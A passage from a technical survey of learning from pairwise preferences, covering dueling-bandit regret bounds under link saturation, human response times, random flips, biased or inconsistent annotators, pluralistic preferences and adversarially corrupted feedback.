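A learner can estimate choice probabilities from comparisons. To convert an error in a probability into an error in Δ, it must divide by the slope of the link at some point between the true and estimated differences. Many earlier analyses used the smallest possible slope everywhere, which inflates every error by a factor of up to 1/κ. When utility is a linear function of d features, several such methods have regret bounds of order d√T/κ. The corresponding bound on average regret per round shrinks like 1/√T, so offsetting a factor of 22,000 would take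 about 485 million times as many rounds. Some of the algorithms also use the inflated errors to decide what to show, which makes them explore more than necessary.

The worst-case slope is too pessimistic for a learner with little regret. The difference in utility between the two options compared in a round is at most the sum of their gaps to the best option. This sum is the round's regret when both options' losses count. If that regret is small, the two options must be nearly tied, so the slope is close to its maximum of 1/4.

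Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that this argument fails if only one option's loss counts. A learner that always compares the best option with terrible ones has no weak regret, but every comparison is saturated. This is a reason to control the loss from both options even in applications where only the better one matters.

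Earlier work, including Di and colleagues' method for corrupted comparisons, used local slopes to remove 1/κ from the leading term for linear utilities. Two papers from September 2026 do so for general reward classes. A reward class is the set of utility functions the learner considers possible, such as all linear functions of some features or all functions a certain neural network can represent. Both papers assume that the link is logistic and that the true utility function belongs to the class.

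### GINOP

The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues is called GINOP, for "Generic INformative OPtimism". It scores each candidate utility function by its log-loss, which adds up −ln(p) over past rounds, where p is the probability that the candidate gave to the answer the person chose. In each round, the learner:

1. finds the function f̂ with the lowest total log-loss;
2. forms a confidence set of all functions whose total log-loss is within a threshold of the lowest;
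3. calculates, for every pair (x, y), the width ω(x, y), which is the largest disagreement between any two functions in the set about the utility difference between x and y;
4. shows the pair with the highest value of f̂(x) + f̂(y) + ω(x, y).

The first two terms favour options that look good, and the third favours pairs that the learner is unsure about. A pair of identical options has zero width, so the learner rarely shows one early on. As the confidence set shrinks, so do the widths, and the learner becomes more likely to show the best option twice.

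Under the rule, half the summed regret of a round is at most ω(x, y), where x and y are the options shown. Suppose the true function is in the confidence set, and let x* be the best option.

1. The true gap between x* and x is at most f̂(x*) − f̂(x) + ω(x*, x), and the gap between x* and y is at most f̂(x*) − f̂(y) + ω(x*, y).
2. The learner preferred (x, y) to (x*, y), so f̂(x*) − f̂(x) is at most ω(x, y) − ω(x*, y). It also preferred (x, y) to (x, x*), so f̂(x*) − f̂(y) is at most ω(x, y) − ω(x*, x).
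3. Substituting these into step 1 and adding the two gaps cancels every term except 2ω(x, y).

Regret can therefore stay high only while the remaining candidate functions differ on the pairs that the learner shows. To bound how long that can last, the paper adapts the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. It is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for each new pair, some candidate function fits all the earlier pairs within a small tolerance but is wrong about the new one by more than that tolerance.

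The original measure uses squared error throughout, which works badly for choices because two functions can differ greatly on a saturated pair and still predict almost the same answers. GINOP's "locally sensitive" version measures the fit to earlier pairs by expected excess log-loss. For the new pair, it uses the squared error times the link's slope at the true difference, so a large error on a saturated pair has little weight. For linear utilities, this dimension is proportional to d, up to a logarithmic factor.

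The resulting bound for linear utilities is of order d√T + d³/κ, ignoring constants and logarithms. (Both papers use the letter κ for what is 1/κ here.) The first term depends on the slope only where the best option is paired with itself, and the slope there is always 1/4. This term matches a lower bound of order d√T. The rounds in which the learner shows clearly inferior options contribute to the second term, which still contains 1/κ.

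### SI-CDB

Zhang and colleagues call their algorithm SI-CDB, for "Saturation-Insensitive Contextual Dueling Bandits". The learner sees a context at the start of each round, such as a prompt, and utilities may depend on it. SI-CDB builds its confidence set from the log-loss in the same way as GINOP, but chooses the two options one after the other:

1. Option a is the one with the highest utility under the best-fitting function, r₁.
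2. The learner then searches over every option b and every function r in the confidence set, and picks the combination with the highest value of 2r(b) − r₁(b) − 2r(a).

Apart from a term that is the same for every b, the formula equals r₁(b) plus twice the amount by which b's lead over a is larger under r than under r₁. The second option is therefore one that already looks good or might turn out to be much better than it looks.

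Let r₂ be the function picked in step 2. The coefficients 2, −1 and −2 ensure that the summed regret of the round is at most r₁'s error in estimating the difference between a and b, plus twice r₂'s error in estimating it. The learner shows this same pair, so the feedback on it gives direct information about both errors.

The proof sorts rounds by a threshold u. If both errors are at most u, the regret is at most 3u, the true difference is at most 3u, and both estimated differences are at most 4u. The slope is then at least σ'(4u), which is not tiny if u is moderate. The proof uses the worst-case slope in every other round, but it shows that the number of these rounds grows only logarithmically with T. The algorithm does not need u as an input.

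To control the errors in the first group, Zhang and colleagues use the localized eluder dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues, which considers only tolerances within a limited range. Ben Yahmed and colleagues argue that the proof in the paper that introduced this dimension has a gap, because it needs the fitted function to be accurate for every option but bounds only the number of rounds in which the function is inaccurate for the option shown. The number of rounds in which it is inaccurate for at least one option could grow in proportion to T. SI-CDB's proof doesn't have this gap, because its two groups of rounds depend only on errors about the pair shown.

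For linear utilities between −B and B, the bound is of order d√(BT) + d²B²/κ². The second term contains the square of the inverse slope, so it is far larger than GINOP's when B is large. The table shows the effect for d = 10, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Bound for linear utilities | Rounds until the first term is larger, B = 1 | Rounds until the first term is larger, B = 5 |
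|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods | d√T/κ | only one term | only one term |
| GINOP | d√T + d³/κ | 0.9 million | 4.9 trillion |
| SI-CDB | d√(BT) + d²B²/κ² | 0.8 million | 3 × 10²¹ |

The new bounds can fall below the old one well before that. With B = 5, GINOP's bound drops below d√T/κ after about 10,000 rounds, and SI-CDB's after about 30 trillion. Neither paper proves that the second term is unavoidable. In many problems it may well be an artefact of the proofs, because a saturated comparison still shows which option is better, and that is often enough to discard the worse one.

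### What GINOP's experiments test

Zhang and colleagues report no experiments. They outline a practical version of SI-CDB that replaces the exact searches with gradient steps, but their guarantee does not cover this version.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran GINOP on simulated choices among 30 options, with 20 repetitions of 2,000 rounds each. GINOP had lower regret than three earlier methods when utility was linear, B was 2 and there were 10, 15 or 20 features. It also beat two methods based on neural networks when utility was a cosine of a linear function.

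A third test used the Ackley function, a standard benchmark with many local peaks and valleys, on the interval from −5 to 5. By the formula in the paper, its values across the 30 options span a range of more than 12, which is large enough to test saturation. GINOP clearly beat two earlier methods and performed about as well as another, by Kayal and colleagues, whose bound also has no 1/κ in its leading term.

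These results support the algorithm more than the theorem. With 10 features and 2,000 rounds, d√T is about 447, while d³/κ is at least 4,000 even without saturation. The d³/κ term therefore dominates the bound in these experiments.

The theoretical confidence set is also too large to be useful over so few rounds. With B = 2 and T = 2,000, the paper's formula gives a threshold above 4,900. A function that gives every option the same utility, and so predicts every comparison at 50%, has a total log-loss of 1,386 after 2,000 rounds, so the set would never have excluded it. A practical learner needs a much smaller threshold than the one in the proof.

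### Are choices as good as direct rewards?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues claim that choices are as efficient as direct rewards. For linear utilities, this is right about how regret eventually grows, since the leading term is of order d√T in both cases and no algorithm can improve on that rate. For general classes of utilities, they say it is hard to assess how tight their bound is.

Fisher information helps to explain the result. If the person could also report how much better the chosen option seemed at that moment, the learner would observe Δ plus logistic noise, and each report would carry information of 1/3 whatever the value of Δ. At a tie, the choice alone carries 1/4, or three quarters as much, so a learner that has narrowed its comparisons to nearly tied options loses little by seeing only choices. At Δ = 5, the choice carries only 2% as much information as the report.

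The claim needs two qualifications. First, rates hide constant factors, and direct rewards may be less noisy than choices. If the learner observed Δ with a standard error of 0.5 in each round, for example, one observation would be as informative as 16 choices between tied options. Second, direct rewards have no saturated phase, so their bounds have no term corresponding to d³/κ. If utilities span a wide range, GINOP's guarantee does not rule out a very long period in which choices are much less efficient than direct rewards.

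### Response times

The time a person takes to decide can show how strongly they prefer the winner, which a saturated choice alone does not. People tend to choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are torn. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds response times to a bandit learner using a version of the drift-diffusion model from psychology.

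In this model, evidence builds up in the person's mind at an average rate of Δ, with random fluctuations. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, and the second when it reaches −a. A cautious person has a high barrier and so decides slowly but consistently. The model makes two predictions:

- The person chooses the first option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2aΔ)), which is the logistic link with 2aΔ in place of Δ.
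- The average decision time is a·tanh(aΔ)/Δ, or a² when Δ = 0.

Choices alone therefore determine only the product aΔ, which is the scale problem again. But if the learner also observes decision times and codes each choice as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals Δ/a. Multiplying aΔ by Δ/a gives Δ², so choices and decision times together determine both Δ and a.

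Suppose one person has preference strength Δ = 1 and caution a = 1, and another has Δ = 0.5 and a = 2. Both choose the first option 88% of the time, but the second person takes four times as long on average. We can use this difference in time to infer that the second person has a weaker preference and is more cautious. This inference still assumes that evidence fluctuates equally strongly in both people, which is a more specific convention about scale than the one it replaces.

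Decision times also help with saturation. The log-likelihood of a choice and its decision time t depends on Δ only through ±aΔ − Δ²t/2. The derivative of this expression, ±a − Δt, has variance equal to the average decision time, so the average decision time is the Fisher information of the choice and time together. The numbers below use a = 1/2, which gives the standard logistic link.

| Δ | Average decision time | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1, choices only | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1, choices and times |
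|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 952 | 525 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 15,042 | 1,014 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

When two options are tied, the response time adds no information about their utility difference, Δ. At Δ = 10, using the response time reduces the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 1,100, because doubling Δ from 5 to 10 halves the average response time but hardly changes the choices.

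Li and colleagues' learner divides the average choice by the average time for each pair, then fits these ratios with a linear regression on the options' features. The regression estimates the utilities divided by a, which is enough to find the best option. The learner has a fixed amount of the person's time, and it eliminates options in stages, dropping those with low estimated utility.

In simulations with 50 comparisons, learning from choices alone improved at first as preferences became stronger, then got worse once too many choices were nearly certain. The learner that also used response times consistently did better, especially when preferences were strong. Li and colleagues also tried concentrating on nearly tied pairs without using response times. This can help in principle, but the learner cannot identify these pairs in advance, and people take longer to choose between them.

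They then fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, and simulated new answers from it. Using response times again reduced the probability of recommending the wrong option. Because the simulated people followed the model exactly, the result doesn't show how well the method would work if real people depart from it.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the idea to stored comparisons and nonlinear utilities. In a stored dataset, a pair may appear only once, so the learner has no average time for it and must predict one. An error in that prediction would carry over into the estimated utilities. The method therefore adds a correction, equal to the actual time minus the predicted time, multiplied by a rough first estimate of Δ, so that small errors in the predicted times and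 in the rough estimate have only a second-order effect.

For linear utilities, Sawarni and colleagues proved that the variance of the choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, while the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. Their method had lower error and regret in a test on about 500,000 generated images. A separate reward model supplied the utilities for this test, and a program simulated the choices and response times.

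Other work deals with differences between people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which studies adapting to new users from examples in a prompt, proves that choices alone do not always allow a model to adapt to a person with unfamiliar preferences, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each annotator their own utilities and therefore their own rate of accumulating evidence.

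Response times are easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that even experiments not designed to study them often have time stamps from which researchers can recover them. They are harder to interpret because, as Li and colleagues warn, online workers' attention varies, so a slow answer may come from someone who was doing something else. Response times also include the time spent taking in the options, which Li and colleagues treat as constant. Ignoring it made little difference in their simulations. With written responses, this time may depend on the text, so a learner that ignores reading time could mistake two long responses for two equally good ones.

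## Random mistakes, biased evaluators and people who disagree

Under the link function, people sometimes pick the worse of two options, but almost never when the utility difference Δ is large. Real answers also contain errors that don't disappear when one option is much better. People tap the wrong button, misread which answer is on the left, or stop paying attention. The simplest model of such errors is random flips. The person chooses as the link function predicts, but the learner receives the opposite answer with probability ε, called the flip rate. Flips occur independently of the pair and of earlier flips.

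### Flips change the link

The learner can see a win for the first option in two ways. Either the person chose it and there was no flip, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(Δ), or the person chose the second option and there was a flip, which has probability ε(1 − σ(Δ)). The observed probability of a win is the sum:

P = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

With ε = 0.1, P stays between 10% and 90%, however large the difference in utility. Subtracting one half from both sides gives P − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(σ(Δ) − ½). So if ε is below one half, the better option still wins more than half of its comparisons, and a larger difference in utility still means a higher win rate. The learner can find the better of two options by comparing them directly, even if it doesn't know ε.

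A learner that knows ε can correct for the flips on average by subtracting ε from the observed win rate and dividing the result by 1 − 2ε. If an option wins 70% of its comparisons and ε = 0.2, the person actually chose it 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83% of the time. The division also makes the sampling error about 1.7 times as large. Some training methods for language models include a similar correction in their loss function.

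When ε is unknown, flips have the same effect as a wrong link, because P is an increasing function of Δ that meets the conditions for a link. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the learner fits the logistic link without allowing for flips. It will estimate true differences of 1, 2 and 5 as 0.78, 1.42 and 2.14, and no pair it compares directly can appear to differ by more than ln 9 ≈ 2.20. As with other wrong links, this can reverse the order of two options that the learner has never compared directly. Suppose A is better than C by 2, C is better than D by 2, and B is better than D by 5. Adding its estimates for the first two pairs, the learner infers that A is better than D by 2.83. It estimates that B is better than D by only 2.14, so it ranks A above B, although B is better by 1.

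The learner can estimate ε from pairs with an obvious winner, since almost every loss by the better option must then be a flip.

### What flips cost

With flips, the Fisher information in one answer is (1 − 2ε)²σ'(Δ)² / [P(1 − P)]. At Δ = 0, P is one half for any ε, so flips multiply the information by (1 − 2ε)². For ε = 0.2 this factor is 0.36, and the learner needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons. This multiple is larger when Δ is further from 0. The table shows how many comparisons of one pair a learner that knows ε needs to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.1.

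| Δ | No flips | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 416 | 625 | 1,111 |
| 1 | 509 | 535 | 872 | 1,658 |
| 2 | 952 | 1,046 | 2,228 | 4,984 |
| 5 | 15,042 | 38,400 | 333,000 | 1.02 million |

At Δ = 5, the learner relies on rare wins by the worse option. With ε = 0.1, that option wins more than one comparison in ten, but nearly all of those wins are flips, which carry no information about Δ. Each comparison therefore provides about 22 times less information. Even one flip in a hundred more than doubles the number of comparisons needed.

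Flips do much less harm to a learner that only has to identify the better option. At Δ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the majority of five answers is right 99.0% of the time, nearly as often as a single answer without flips (99.3%).

The formula gives the same information for a flip rate of ε as for 1 − ε. A person who always answers in reverse is therefore as informative as one who never makes a mistake, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers. A person's answers are useless only when ε = ½, which makes them coin tosses. But the learner can't tell from someone's choices alone that they are answering in reverse. Someone with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 who reverses 90% of their answers gives each answer with the same probability as someone with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 who reverses 10%. To tell them apart, the learner needs questions with known answers, or other people who share the same preferences.

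### Evaluators with different flip rates

*Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* (Tang, Zhou and Huang, 2025) studies evaluators who have the same underlying choice probabilities but different flip rates. In each round, an arbitrary evaluator arrives and the learner picks two options to show them. The best option has the highest Borda score, and regret is the gap between that score and the average score of the two options shown.

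If the learner knows each evaluator's flip rate, it proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of options i and j, it records s_m, the share of comparisons in which evaluator m reported that i won.
2. It finds the probability p for which the predicted shares, ε_m + (1 − 2ε_m)p, are closest to the recorded ones in squared error. The solution is the sum of (1 − 2ε_m)(s_m − ε_m) over evaluators, divided by the sum of (1 − 2ε_m)².
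3. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate and averages over opponents, which gives every option an optimistic Borda score.
4. It shows the pair with the highest total score.

Suppose the true probability that i beats j is 70%, and two evaluators have flip rates of 0.1 and 0.8. The first reports a win for i 66% of the time and the second 38% of the time. A plain average gives 52%, which looks like a tie. The formula gives (0.8 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.42)/(0.64 + 0.36) = 0.70. The second evaluator's weight, 1 − 2ε, is negative, so the formula reverses their answers. Tang and colleagues say that feedback that opposes the truth reduces regret just as matching feedback does.

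When the numbers of options and evaluators are fixed, the paper's bound on average regret per round is of order √(log T/T)/Γ. Γ is the average of (1 − 2ε_m)² over the evaluators, where ε_m is evaluator m's flip rate. It is 1 if nobody makes mistakes and close to 0 if everyone's answers are nearly random. The bound seems somewhat loose. If every evaluator has a flip rate of 0.2, the bound is 2.8 times as large as it would be without mistakes, but the error in the estimated probabilities is only 1.7 times as large.

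When the flip rates are unknown, the learner estimates the choice probabilities as if its current flip rates were right, then re-estimates each evaluator's flip rate from how well their answers match those probabilities, and repeats. A penalty keeps the flip rates from moving too far at once. The starting point matters because replacing every p by 1 − p and every ε by 1 − ε leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well: a group that mostly answers honestly, or a group with the opposite preferences whose answers are mostly reversed.

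The regret bound for this version has an extra term for the reliability lost when the learner has to estimate the flip rates. Average regret goes to zero only if that term shrinks over time. In experiments, the algorithms had up to 86.9% less regret than the baselines, and they helped most when the evaluators were more biased and the options more alike.

The word "bias" has an unusual meaning here. Each evaluator has one flip rate for all pairs, so the errors don't favour any kind of option. By contrast, an evaluator who likes long answers chooses correctly when the better answer is longer and tends to choose wrongly when it is shorter. No single flip rate describes that evaluator, and correcting for one would not remove the preference for length. A model of this bias has to add a term to Δ that depends on the difference in length.

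### People who want different things

Treating errors as flipped answers makes sense only if everyone has the same preferences. When people want different things, their answers conflict even if nobody makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the answers but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as who gave the answers or which instructions that person followed. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often, a logistic fit to the pooled answers ranks the options by their Borda scores.

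The reasoning is short:

1. At the best fit, a small change in an option's utility doesn't improve the fit. With the logistic link, this means that the option's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. (The theorem adds a small penalty on large utilities, which doesn't affect the argument.)
2. The average predicted win rate rises with the option's fitted utility, and it does so by the same formula for every option, if we count each option as winning half the time against itself.
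3. The option with the higher fitted utility is therefore always the one with the higher observed average, which is its Borda score.

This result also means that random flips don't change the ranking if the flip rate is below one half, because they change every Borda score by the same increasing function. The mistake about A and B above was possible only because some pairs were missing from the data. A dueling bandit learner can't rely on this result, because it chooses its own pairs and soon stops showing bad options.

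With mixed preferences, the Borda order may differ from the order of average utility. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes, so few want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers lose 0.1 in utility when an answer mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 5. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.92. But if everyone picks the answer they like better, 80% of choices favour the answer that omits the grant, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

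If the low-income students gained only 0.05, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.07, but every choice would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no deterministic algorithm can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons, however many it is given.

Randomness in individual choices can help. If the same customers choose according to the logistic link, the 80% are nearly indifferent and pick the answer with the grant 47.5% of the time, while the other 20% almost always pick it, so 58% of the pooled choices favour it. The link saturates, which limits the effect, and a gain of 50 would produce the same 58%.

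Average utility isn't always the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a few people with extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the two orders agree when hidden context, like Thurstone's noise, adds an independent draw from the same distribution to each option's utility. The grant example doesn't meet this condition because opinions about the grant vary much more than opinions about the alternative.

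Their own method fits a distribution of utilities to each option instead of a single number, and a wide distribution indicates conflicting answers. They tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. They then used the reward models to score pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. Ranking responses by the lowest percentile of their distribution cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

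### How often annotators agree

Two people who judge the same pair of machine-written answers usually agree about 70% to 80% of the time. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and regulation than on the arts or daily life. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement close to 80% on 300 pairs, and gives 60% to 75% for comparison. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers sided with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, but they generally saw different versions of the answers, which may explain some of the disagreement.

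Agreement also depends on whether people can call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators judged the same 120 pairs with ties allowed. After the researchers dropped one annotator who agreed less with the others, 63% of the disagreements among the remaining five were between a tie and a definite choice. When two annotators both picked a side, their Cohen's kappa averaged 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), which corresponds to about 84% agreement if each side wins equally often. A dueling bandit learner doesn't allow ties, so people who see no difference have to guess.

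An agreement rate doesn't reveal why people disagree. If everyone picks one answer with probability q, two people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For q = 0.85 this is 74.5%, or roughly 75%, and at least three situations would produce it:

| Cause of the disagreement | Same person, same pair again | Pairs that everyone finds obvious |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is clearly better, but 15% of answers are flips | 75% agreement | 75% agreement |
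| No flips, and the link gives a choice probability of 0.85 | 75% agreement | Nearly 100% |
| No randomness, but 15% of people have the opposite taste | 100% agreement | 100% |

The cause of the disagreement affects what a choice probability of 0.85 implies about the utilities. If the disagreement comes from the ordinary randomness of the link, Δ = 1.73. If it comes from flips, Δ could be 5 or 50, and if it comes from differences in taste, no single Δ describes the group. Asking the same person the same question again can separate differences in taste from the other two causes, and pairs in which one option is obviously better can separate flips from the randomness of the link.

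The same arithmetic casts doubt on the claim in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* that the experts' 71.4% agreement is a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on their answers. If every expert picked the generally preferred report with the same probability on every pair, that probability would be 82.7%, and a model that always picked the preferred report would match an individual expert 82.7% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only in the extreme case where experts always agree on some pairs and are equally likely to pick either report on all the others.

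### How often people agree with themselves

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to a question of their own. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called the answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A link function predicts a difference in this direction, but a large Δ should give a rate far above 73.9%. Some of the changed judgments may be flips, or "much better" may not mean a very large Δ. Participants could also say "about the same", so not every change was a reversal. With only 75 comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%.

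In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four language models at once, then rated and ranked them. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. The average rank correlation implies that the two methods put about 79% of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. People gave their ratings and rankings in one sitting, so changing preferences are unlikely to explain the differences. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified people were inconsistent and sometimes intransitive, especially on harder questions.

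If answers are independent, people can't on average agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves on the same pairs. The rates for repeated judgments by the same person, 68% and 79%, are about as low as those for different people. Much of the disagreement between annotators might therefore come from individual inconsistency rather than real differences in taste. But these figures come from different tasks, and testing this requires one dataset with both repeated judgments by the same person and judgments of the same pairs by different people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) provides the second kind, with 2,582 prompts each annotated by at least ten people.

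### Errors that lean one way

More data from the same source reduces the effect of random errors but not of errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. An answer's position on the screen seems to matter only a little. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order of the four models, and people ranked the one in last position best 28.6% of the time, against 23% to 24% for each of the others. The last position had 1.19 times the odds of the first, which would turn an even split between two options into 54% to 46%.

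Length has a stronger association with choice. In the same experiment, each additional 100 characters in a model's first response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that people preferred it. Under the logistic link, this corresponds to a utility increase of 0.45, which would turn an even split into 61% to 39%. The responses averaged about 260 to 355 characters, so 100 more is a big increase. Longer responses may also contain more useful material, so this doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake.

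Yang and colleagues then rewrote the lower-quality answer in a pair to reverse which answer was longer, and collected 300 new comparisons from returning lawyers. They estimated that length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better answer. This estimate assumes that being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Even if that is true, the estimate may not measure a bias, because a legal answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better.

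Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. When one person scored two nearly identical items on a 100-point scale, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 cases. One annotator scored the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, about harmful prompts, the less consistent annotators rated harm 13.2 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

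Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that these errors are directional and don't average out. The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is convincing, but the link with harm ratings could have another explanation. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so high ratings could make people look reliable. The ratings are also numerical scores, which may be noisier than choices between two answers.

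### Do people improve with practice?

Cheng and colleagues assume that people misjudge their own utilities less over time. At round t, the error in perceived utility is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is the imperfection rate. With ρ = 0.5, this limit at round 100 is a tenth of what it was at round 1, while with ρ = 1 it never shrinks.

The support they cite is indirect. Two of their references are behavioural studies of how people explore unfamiliar choices. Two others are models of recommender systems, and Cheng and colleagues themselves describe such work as assuming that users learn their preferences gradually.

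Direct evidence from annotation is mixed. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people look for techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. Their time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and they felt more competent. Experts also gave fuller descriptions. But agreement between annotators on the techniques barely changed, from 0.319 to 0.327 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

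*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found that annotation quality declined over time. Three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in batches, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they had stopped thinking about each text. Agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches.

Neither experiment was large or used pairwise preferences, so they don't rule out the assumption. The assumption is more plausible for people who choose restaurants or videos for themselves and find out after each choice whether they enjoyed it. Annotators who judge answers for other people often get no such feedback, and they get tired. For them, a constant error rate, or one that rises during a long session, seems at least as reasonable as one that falls towards zero.

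## Arbitrary corruption and the losses no learner can avoid

A learner can correct for random flips because they follow a simple pattern, but answers from fake accounts and dishonest reviewers may not follow one. To cover these cases, researchers assume an adversary who can corrupt any answers, up to a limit on the total amount of corruption. They then ask how much regret a learner must incur in the worst case.

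### Before or after the learner picks its pair

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil (2021), in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption*, have the adversary move before the learner. Each round goes like this:

1. Chance settles the result of every possible comparison, including those the learner will not ask for.
2. The adversary sees all these results and reverses as many as it likes.
3. The learner picks a pair and sees that pair's result, reversed or not.

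This is a weak adversary. It knows everything the learner has done so far, but it must decide whether to flip the next answer before it sees the pair. Di and colleagues study a strong adversary, which decides after seeing both the pair and the person's true answer.

An adversary needs much less corruption if it sees the pair first. Suppose a learner tries option B at random in one round out of a hundred, and the adversary wants to spoil ten of B's comparisons. A strong adversary waits for B to come up and flips at most ten results. A weak adversary doesn't know when B will come up, so it has to tamper with B's results in about 1,000 rounds. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) describes the same tactic for numerical rewards, where the adversary waits until a rarely chosen option comes up and corrupts that result because the learner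 gives it a large weight. A weak adversary can do this too if the learner's choices are predictable, which is why Agarwal and colleagues' learner picks one of its two options at random.

Di and colleagues consider the strong adversary more realistic. They are surely right about dishonest annotators, because an annotator sees both options before answering. The weak adversary better describes someone who programs fake clicks in advance without knowing what the site will show.

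Cheng and colleagues model a person's misjudgment as a shift c inside the link function, so the probability of picking the first option is σ(Δ + c). The shift may depend on the pair, on earlier rounds and on the true utilities, so its timing is as unrestricted as a strong adversary's. The only limit is on its size, which at round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1).

### What a budget of C buys

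Papers measure the corruption budget C differently. Di and colleagues count flips in the answers that the learner sees, while Agarwal and colleagues count flips over all pairs, seen or not. Ten options form 45 pairs, so by this second count an adversary who reverses every result in one round uses 45 units to corrupt one visible answer. The guarantee for Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm is less affected, because it depends only on flips in the nine pairs that include the best option. Other papers with a weak adversary count only the largest corruption in each round, which would be 1 in this example.

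He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, point out that the total corruption that reaches the learner is never more than the sum of the largest corruption to any action in each round. A regret guarantee stated in terms of the corruption that reaches the learner therefore still holds if C is that sum, which is how corruption is counted for the weak adversary.

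The budget for shifts is the sum of their sizes. Because the logistic link has a slope of at most 1/4, a shift c changes the choice probability by at most |c|/4.

A strong adversary can imitate any shift by flipping comparison results. To lower an option's chance of winning from p to q, it flips a fraction (p − q)/p of that option's wins, which takes p − q flips per comparison on average. Imitating shifts that add up to S therefore takes at most S/4 flips on average. If the constant is 1 and T = 10,000, shifts can add up to about 1,333 when ρ = 0.75, which takes at most 333 flips on average, and to about 199 when ρ = 0.5, which takes at most 50.

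The conversion doesn't work in the other direction. At Δ = 5, a shift of 1 towards the worse option lowers the better option's chance of winning only from 99.3% to 98.2%. It takes a shift of 5 to make the two options equally likely to win. No finite shift makes the better option certain to lose, but a strong adversary can make it lose with a single flip.

### The price of C flips

A lower bound says that every learner, however clever, does at least this badly on some problem. The three main ones, ignoring constants, are:

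| Problem | Corruption | Regret is at least of order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of options (Agarwal and colleagues) | C flips, weak adversary | C |
| Utility linear in d features (Di and colleagues) | C flips, strong adversary | (d√T + dC)/κ |
| Continuous range of options in d dimensions (Cheng and colleagues) | Shifts of size t^(ρ−1) | d times the larger of √T and T^ρ |

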